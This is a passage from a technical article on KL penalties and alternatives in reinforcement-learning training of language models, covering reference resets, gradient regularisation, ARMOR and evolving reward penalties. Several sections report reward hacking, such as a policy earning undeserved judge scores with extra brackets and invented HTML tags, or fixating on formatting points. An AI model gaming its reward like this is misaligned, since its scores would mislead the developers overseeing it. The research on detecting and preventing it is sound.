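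Another of their experiments shows that the reference model's probabilities can be a poor guide. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for 500 steps with the log-probability of its answers under the original model as the only reward. This is the part of the KL penalty that favours text likely under the reference model, without the part that favours variety. Accuracy fell from 63.5% at an early checkpoint to 19.6% by the end, because short answers tend to have higher total probability and the policy moved toward them. With correctness as the only reward and no KL penalty, accuracy was 66.8% at the early checkpoint and 66.9% at the end. For a small model and a run of this length, the correctness reward alone was enough to keep training stable.

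### What a reference copy costs

At two bytes per parameter, a reference model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes. The policy takes up 432 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, a common figure for full training, which includes gradients and the optimiser's running averages. The reference adds an eighth to that. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the reference copy would take up 5.6 terabytes.

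The reference model also has to process every sampled response once. This takes about a third as much compute as the policy's own update, though in agent training much of the time goes to generating responses and running commands. Removing the penalty therefore brings a moderate saving, which is a good reason to drop it if it isn't useful but doesn't show whether it is.

### Limits on each update

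Training without a KL penalty still limits how far the policy can move at one time. Large training systems generate responses with one copy of the policy and update another, and the limits have changed because of the gap between the two copies' probabilities. Rounding differences cause a small gap even when the copies have identical parameters. Lambert argues that in long agent tasks, the gap between the copies causes failures more often than drift from the starting model does.

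PPO and GRPO measure how far the policy has moved by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which is misleading for rare tokens. Raising a good token's probability from 0.001 to 0.003 triples it and far exceeds a 20% limit, though the policy as a whole has hardly changed. Lowering a bad token's probability from 0.95 to 0.80 changes the policy much more, but the ratio is 0.84, which is within the limit.

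Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates the change in the distribution instead. In the version that Ivison and colleagues used, the estimate is the absolute difference between the sampled token's two probabilities, and the program can leave a token out of the update when this difference exceeds 0.1. It could therefore leave out the token in the second change above, where the difference is 0.15, but not the one in the first, where it is 0.002.

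IcePop, which GLM-5 uses, keeps the ratio but masks tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range. *Kimi K2.5* similarly masks tokens based on the log-ratio, regardless of the sign of the advantage. Its developers found this essential for stability in long tasks that involve many tool calls. They also subtract a multiple of the squared log-ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the samples.

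All of these methods limit the size of each step, not the total distance from the starting model. A token with a probability of 0.001 can pass 0.5 after 35 updates that each raise it by 20%. With DPPO's threshold of 0.1, about ten updates can take a token's probability from near 0 to near 1. Penalising movement from the previous policy has the same weakness. If every round reached its optimum, 500 rounds with a KL penalty of β = 10 toward the previous policy would produce the same policy as one round with β = 0.02 toward the starting model, and further rounds would weaken the effective penalty even more.

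Total drift may still stay moderate in practice. Lambert reports a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B with β = 0 and a verifiable reward. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the KL divergence from the starting model rose at first and then fluctuated. This is only one successful run, and its objective did not guarantee that drift would stay moderate.

### TMax and the price of stability

In terminal agents, a KL penalty can both help and hurt. Ivison and colleagues planned runs of 500 steps, but training often collapsed after about 300. Stability depended heavily on the number of turns, in each of which the agent issues a command and reads the result. Instability didn't appear in pilot runs with fewer than 5 turns and grew after 10, but many of the tasks needed 20 or more.

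Adding a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the overall reward. The final recipe therefore sets β to zero. It uses DPPO, which seemed to limit collapse better than GRPO, with groups of 32 responses. It also uses higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, which reduces the mismatch between the two copies.

Ivison and colleagues give no figures for the runs with a penalty, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. Stability also mattered less in their setup because they tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the best. A late collapse prevented further training but didn't spoil the model they released. They expect longer stable runs to give considerably better results. If so, a penalty that lowers the reward at step 300 might still produce a better model by step 1,000, and their experiment doesn't rule this out.

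### RL's Razor

Developers also want a model to keep its other abilities while it learns a new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to preserve these abilities without a KL penalty. Many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning favours those close to the starting model because it learns from responses the policy already produces.

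Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 40% of the time and by a rare method 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. The table compares three ways of reaching 99% accuracy. In the row without a penalty, the model is trained with the exact policy gradient and has one adjustable parameter for each outcome. In the last row, the model imitates worked solutions that nearly all use the rare method.

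| Policy | Common method | Rare method | Wrong | KL, policy against start | KL, start against policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| No penalty | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 1.72 |
| Imitation | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.16 | 3.20 |

The penalised policy has the lowest divergence possible at this accuracy. Reinforcement learning without a penalty comes close to this minimum, while imitation moves about three times as far from the starting model by the first measure. Imitation would also have kept the policy close if the worked solutions had used the two methods in the starting model's proportions.

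Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to move objects. For each task, they compared GRPO without a KL penalty against imitation of correct examples. They tried many settings and measured how much performance fell on unrelated tests. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with GRPO had lost less performance on the unrelated tests.

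To find out why, they took a much smaller network that could classify images of digits and clothing, and trained it further on digits alone. When they plotted forgetting against the KL divergence on the new task, the results followed a single curve, whichever method had trained the network. The curve fitted with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.71 for the language models. This divergence runs from the starting model to the policy, the opposite direction to the usual penalty. GRPO's faulty k3 term happens to penalise the same direction.

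Policies trained on their own samples forgot less whether or not the training also pushed down wrong answers, so negative updates don't explain the difference. When the researchers trained the small network to imitate labels chosen to minimise the divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Training a policy on its own samples is therefore one way to keep it close to its starting point, and that closeness seems to be what protects its other abilities.

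Other results support this. Lambert cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to navigate from images using directions such as north and east, then had to use left and right instead. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation reduced it to 1.3%. Ivison and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter terminal agent, trained without a penalty, also improved on tasks it hadn't trained on. Its score rose from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on AIME problems with access to a terminal. Those skills are fairly close to the training tasks, so the scores provide little evidence about other behavior, such as how it treats people in conversation.

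### The case for keeping a penalty

*RL's Razor* can also support an explicit penalty. If forgetting rises with the divergence, a long run that keeps drifting will forget more, and training on the policy's own samples only slows this down. The experiments compared reinforcement learning with imitation, so they don't rule out a benefit from adding a penalty. The best evidence against relying on a penalty is the older InstructGPT result, in which scores on standard tests fell even at β = 2 and mixing in ordinary text worked better. A developer who wants to preserve particular abilities probably does better to include them in the training data than to rely on a penalty applied to other prompts.

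The case for a KL penalty is stronger when it comes to diversity. In the table, both methods earn the same reward, yet without a penalty the rare one falls from 10% to 3%. Policy-gradient updates strengthen common right answers more than rare ones, so continued training would nearly eliminate the rare method. With the penalty, the two keep their original ratio of 4 to 1. Mittal and colleagues also warn that the model can collapse onto a single best response. This can happen even with a perfect reward, as Korbak and colleagues had argued for RLHF, so replacing a reward model with a check doesn't remove the risk of collapse.

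Yu and colleagues found a version of this problem in DAPO. With GRPO's ordinary clipping, the policy's answers soon became nearly identical. The clipping limits the increase in a token's probability to 20% per update, so a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Raising the upper limit to 28% gave rare tokens more room to rise and kept the answers more varied. The higher limit makes exploration easier, but unlike a KL penalty, it doesn't penalize the policy for dropping a rare method that earns no more reward than a common one.

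A KL penalty can also stabilize training when the samples are out of date. Collapses in TMax were milder with a penalty, and the runs on old responses in *A Comedy of Estimators* were stable only with a suitable one. DPPO and IcePop address this kind of failure more directly. Neither TMax nor Kimi K2.5 reports a comparison showing whether a small penalty still helps alongside a limit like the ones in DPPO and IcePop when both are well tuned.

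The most widely accepted reason to keep a KL penalty is still that the reward is learned. Mittal and colleagues associate the penalty mainly with tasks that have no objective check, where the policy can exploit the reward, although they also list DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 among the large projects that used it. Lambert, who helped develop TMax's penalty-free recipe, also links the penalty's smaller role to verifiable rewards being harder to over-optimise. This reasoning doesn't cover a model such as Kimi K2.5, which learns from checks on some prompts and from judges on others. DeepSeek-V3.2 varies the strength of its penalty by domain. With this approach, a developer could set β to zero for mathematics and keep a penalty wherever a learned judge supplies the score.

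## Moving the reference model and replacing the KL penalty

Developers who keep a KL penalty have to decide which model the policy should stay close to. In most of the experiments so far, it was the model that training started from, and even the chi-squared penalty changes only how drift from that model is measured. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) find that moving the reference model during training often gives a better policy than tuning β. They also propose a method that needs no reference model.

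### Reference resets

ProRL, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025 for long reasoning runs, keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy, a step called a reference reset. Immediately after a reset the two models are identical, so the divergence is zero and the policy can move again. ProRL also clears the optimiser's running averages. According to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ProRL resets the reference because training with a fixed one stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated divergence dominates the objective.

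*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes replacing the reference model every 400 steps while training R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with β at 0.001. Such resets are therefore compatible with training at a very large scale, but we can't tell from one successful run how much they contributed.

The formula for the optimal policy shows what resets should do. Suppose training runs in k stages, each stage reaches its optimum, and a reset separates each stage from the next. The first two stages give

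π_1(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z_1(x)

π_2(y|x) = π_1(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z_2(x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(2 · r(x, y) / β) / (Z_1(x) · Z_2(x)).

Every further stage multiplies in another exp(r(x, y) / β), so after k stages the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / (β/k)).

This is the optimal policy for a single stage with a penalty of β/k toward the original reference model. By this argument, R1-Zero's 26 stages would have reduced its β to about 0.00004.

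On this account, resets should make over-optimisation worse. In the airport example at β = 1, one reset changes the three probabilities from 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 to 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. The average true worth of the answers falls from 0.40 to 0.32, and to 0.20 after ten stages.

### Better summaries than any tuned β

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested resets on the Reddit summaries. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the training pairs and judge the results. They trained policies with Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and reset the reference model every 200 steps. The table shows the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the dataset's own.

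| Policy | Before training | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped GRPO by 8 to 16 points on three models and made no real difference on the fourth. For Pythia 1B, none of the six values of β tried with a fixed reference reached as high a gold reward as resets did.

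They also compared five stages at β = 0.3 with one at β = 0.06, which the formula predicts should end up alike. After 1,200 steps, one stage past the point where they should match, the two runs had roughly the same proxy reward, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Keeping the original reference and dividing β by the stage number also did worse than resetting it, although the optimum at every stage is the same.

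The formula describes only the optimum, so two runs with the same optimum can differ in the route they take and in how close they get to it. The implementation may also matter. These runs used the standard penalty in the TRL library, which puts k3 in the loss and therefore has the gradient of the opposite KL divergence. With that gradient, k stages at β are no longer exactly equivalent to one stage at β/k. In the airport example, one k3 stage at β = 1 gives an average true worth of 0.33, while ten k3 stages at β = 10 give 0.39, at the same average proxy reward of 1.35. The numbers in that example are arbitrary, but this effect could explain part of the puzzle. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because moving the reference also helped in the 2025 experiment on corrected reward models, which used PPO, and PPO normally puts k1 in the reward.

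### Flat maxima and accurate rewards

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues explain the result by the shape of the reward around the policy. A maximum is sharp if small changes to the policy's parameters lower the average reward a lot, and flat if they barely lower it. They claim that reward models tend to be wrong at sharp maxima, and that resets steer training toward flat ones.

The argument for the first half of the claim has two steps. At a flat maximum, responses that are close to each other usually get similar proxy rewards. If the true reward also changes gradually from one response to its neighbours, then two close responses with very different proxy rewards must reveal an error in the proxy. Let δ be the largest distance at which two responses count as close, L the most that true reward can change per unit of distance, K a larger gap in proxy reward, and P the share of sampled pairs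 that are close but differ by more than K. The proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(L · δ))² · P.

For example, if the true rewards of close responses differ by at most 0.5, and a tenth of the sampled pairs are close responses whose proxy rewards differ by more than 3, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

The proof assumes that the proxy reward varies smoothly and that the policy's actions are continuous and normally distributed around a mean, as in some robot controllers. Language models instead choose from discrete tokens, and there is no agreed measure of distance between texts. The researchers acknowledge this gap and suggest measuring distance between the model's internal states. They also concede that the true reward may not change gradually in reasoning tasks. Changing one digit of a correct answer makes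 the answer wrong but barely changes the text.

Sharp maxima imply errors, but a reward model can also be wrong at a flat maximum. If it consistently overrates long answers, for example, a whole region of them can have similar, inflated scores. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues warn that favouring flat maxima could even cause reward hacking in such a case, though they didn't see it happen.

The researchers' evidence for language models is a correlation. In a run with Pythia 1B, the size of the policy gradient jumped after each reset while the reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses all shrank. The researchers measured sharpness as the largest drop in reward among 32 random changes to the parameters. Because the gradient kept shrinking after the reward had stopped rising, they expected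 longer stages to work better. Longer stages did work better, but stages of 400 steps took too much compute for regular use.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues speculate that the same theory explains why resets didn't help DPO. DPO has no separate reward model, so there may be no sharp maxima of the proxy to avoid.

### Gradient regularisation

If resets work by finding flat regions, training could look for those regions directly. Gradient regularisation maximises

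average proxy reward − γ · (length of the policy gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating the second term exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network, so the program estimates its effect from two ordinary gradients.

1. It samples responses, scores them, and computes g_1, the gradient of the loss (the negative of the average reward).
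2. It shifts the parameters by h · g_1, a tiny step toward lower reward, and computes the gradient g_2 there from the same responses.
3. It restores the original parameters and updates them using g_1 + γ · (g_2 − g_1) / h in place of g_1.

The difference between g_2 and g_1 measures how fast the slope changes nearby, and adding it moves the parameters toward places where the slope is gentler. In the mathematics experiments, γ and h were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to g_2 and, apart from clipping, the program updated the policy with the gradient from the shifted point.

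Gradient regularisation adds little to training time because most of that time goes to generating responses. In the experiments on harder mathematics problems, generation took 7.4 seconds per step on average, while the policy update took 0.06 seconds without gradient regularisation and 0.15 seconds with it.

A small gradient doesn't always mean the reward is trustworthy. If each response in the airport example has its own parameter, the gradient vanishes when the policy always gives the invented timetable, and the regularised objective is highest there. Any protection against this must come from how a neural network treats related responses, so the experiments are more informative than the proof.

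### Chat with a learned reward model

The main test against a tuned KL penalty used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and later judged the policies against reference answers.

| Regularisation | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
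| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers ran the whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a new starting policy and reward model each time. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all three runs, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. Resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model. The 6-point lead at 3 billion parameters comes from one run per setting, with two values of β.

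Resets did no better than an ordinary KL penalty here, unlike on the summaries. Gradient regularisation also seems to rank differently on the summaries. In single runs comparing versions of gradient regularisation, the best Pythia 1B policy scored 58.4%, below the 62.2% for a tuned KL penalty and the 78.1% for resets. Those runs were meant for comparison with one another and may have been shorter, but they still cast doubt on whether gradient regularisation captures everything that makes resets work.

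### Mathematics with a rule and with a judge

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues then trained two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In one version, a rule compared the answer with the known solution. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the known solution and graded each response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test questions, as measured by the rule.

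| Regularisation | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the larger model was trained on the judge's scores without regularisation, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In the matching run with the smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early. The policy had learned to get undeserved high scores by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The length of the gradient rose when this began, as the theory predicts. Both the KL penalty and gradient regularisation prevented the collapse in accuracy, but gradient regularisation gave much better accuracy.

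However, the KL penalty was at a disadvantage. The researchers took β = 0.05 from the chat experiments and didn't tune it for mathematics. They didn't tune γ either, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation. A smaller β might have narrowed the gap, particularly with the rule, where training without any penalty beat training with the KL penalty.

The reward rule allowed a mild kind of reward hacking, because a correct answer earned up to 2 points while correct formatting could earn up to 3. Without regularisation, the smaller model concentrated on formatting. Regularisation made its formatting slightly worse but raised its accuracy.

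On MATH, a harder set, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% with gradient regularisation and 54.8% without. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues report that the unregularised policy kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250 while getting worse on harder ones. The drop did not grow steadily with difficulty, since accuracy fell by 2.3 points on the second-easiest fifth of the questions, the largest drop, and by 0.9 points on the hardest fifth.

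The policies in these experiments had at most 3 billion parameters, and the mathematics responses were at most 1,024 tokens long. Developers have mostly dropped the KL penalty for much larger models that write far longer solutions or act over many turns. Gradient regularisation has not yet been tested against a tuned penalty on such models.

### ARMOR's anchor responses

A reference model can also supply responses to learn from. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies runs in which the reward on training questions keeps rising while accuracy on new questions falls. The check on answers is equally reliable for both sets of questions, so the policy is exploiting the training set rather than a flaw in the check.

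They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its AIME 2024 score began to drop, then returned to the best checkpoint and continued training with it as the reference model. At β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At β = 1, it prevented the decline but also stopped the improvement. The result was the same with k2 in the loss, which has the correct gradient, so the flaw in k3 doesn't explain it. Using the original base model as the reference made performance deteriorate quickly.

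Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the divergence. Suppose the reference model divides its correct solutions equally among four methods, and the policy uses one of them almost exclusively. If the probability of each of the other three falls from 0.001 to one in a million, the usual divergence rises only from 1.36 to 1.39 nats, while the opposite one rises from 3.8 to 9.0. The usual penalty therefore barely increases when a method disappears. But k3 in the loss has the gradient of the opposite divergence, and it failed too. The problem is more probably that both penalties rely on the policy's own responses, which almost never include a method the policy has nearly abandoned.

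ARMOR addresses this by drawing four responses to each question from the reference model and adding a correct one to the policy's group. This anchor response has a reward of 1 in a group that also contains wrong answers, so its advantage is positive and the update makes it more likely. ARMOR samples new anchors each time, which adds roughly 25% more sampling. Huang and colleagues suggest that reusing stored anchors could reduce this, but leave it for future work.

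The second part of ARMOR changes the probability ratio that GRPO and DAPO clip. It replaces the policy's probability, in both the numerator and the denominator, with a blend of about 90% policy and 10% reference model. This loosens the clipping limit for tokens the reference model favours. With the settings for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a token with probability 0.01 could ordinarily rise to 0.0128 in one update. With the blend, it can rise to 0.022 if the reference model gives it a probability of 0.5.

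The next table compares the best checkpoint before the decline with the best one after further training. The mathematics score is the average over the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC competitions. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. QAE is a method related to DAPO that uses a quantile of the group's rewards as its baseline.

| Model and first method | Further steps | Mathematics | GPQA |
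|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 200 | 40.6% to 45.8% | 38.3% to 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 240 | 43.1% to 44.8% | 40.8% to 39.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 220 | 45.6% to 54.3% | 49.9% to 56.3% |

The anchors and the new ratio have separate roles. Training with anchors and an ordinary ratio was stable but levelled off at a lower score. When the new ratio was used without anchors, the score peaked higher than DAPO's and then collapsed.

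ARMOR also moves its reference model, and the results depended on when it did so. On the 7-billion-parameter model, resetting the reference every 80 to 160 steps worked better than keeping it fixed. On Qwen3, resetting it at every step brought fast gains at first but made training unstable later, and freezing the reference after 110 or 180 steps preserved the gains. All the training used mathematics problems whose answers could be checked reliably, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The method also requires the reference model to produce a correct answer, so it has no direct equivalent for open-ended writing scored by a learned reward.

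### Penalties that evolve during training

The most cautious way to use a learned reward is to train on it only briefly, because longer use risks reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* added preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage for this reason. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) try to extend such training by correcting the reward as the policy learns to exploit it.

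In the Dynalize method, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores every five steps. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly and writes at most one new rule against them. A smaller model checks every response against the current rules. The program leaves the reward model unchanged but subtracts 0.5 from the score for each rule broken, and it drops a rule once no response breaks it.

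The rules add absolute labels to a score learned from comparisons, but the update is still relative to the group. If all 16 responses in a group break the same rule, they all lose 0.5, so the group's mean also falls by 0.5 and their advantages stay the same. A rule can therefore discourage a habit only while some responses in the group still avoid it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token, on clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained it with the reward model alone, the reward model's scores kept rising while scores on independent benchmarks peaked and then fell. On counselling, scored from 1 to 6, the benchmark score fell from 3.69 to 3.39 with the reward model alone, while with evolving penalties it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. On creative writing, scored out of 100, it fell from 58.9 to 56.0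 with the reward model alone and from 62.1 to 60.8 with evolving penalties. The model that wrote the rules also judged the benchmarks, but two other judges found similar or larger gaps on counselling.

Without penalties, the model developed obvious habits. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end of training nearly every story contained the word "galactic".

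Both versions included a term that limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated the samples. Neither was compared with a tuned penalty toward a fixed reference, so it is unknown whether evolving penalties can replace such a penalty or would work better alongside one. Each run lasted 200 steps and covered one task, and a policy that trains on many tasks at once may develop habits that are harder to spot in 32 responses.

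Baldo and colleagues also tried the more obvious remedy, retraining the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which the better response broke none of the discovered rules and the worse one broke at least one, and added them to the original 30,000. The new reward model was about as accurate on test pairs as the old one (78.6% versus 78.5%). A policy trained on it still improved at first and then got worse, mostly because it developed habits that the first policy hadn't.
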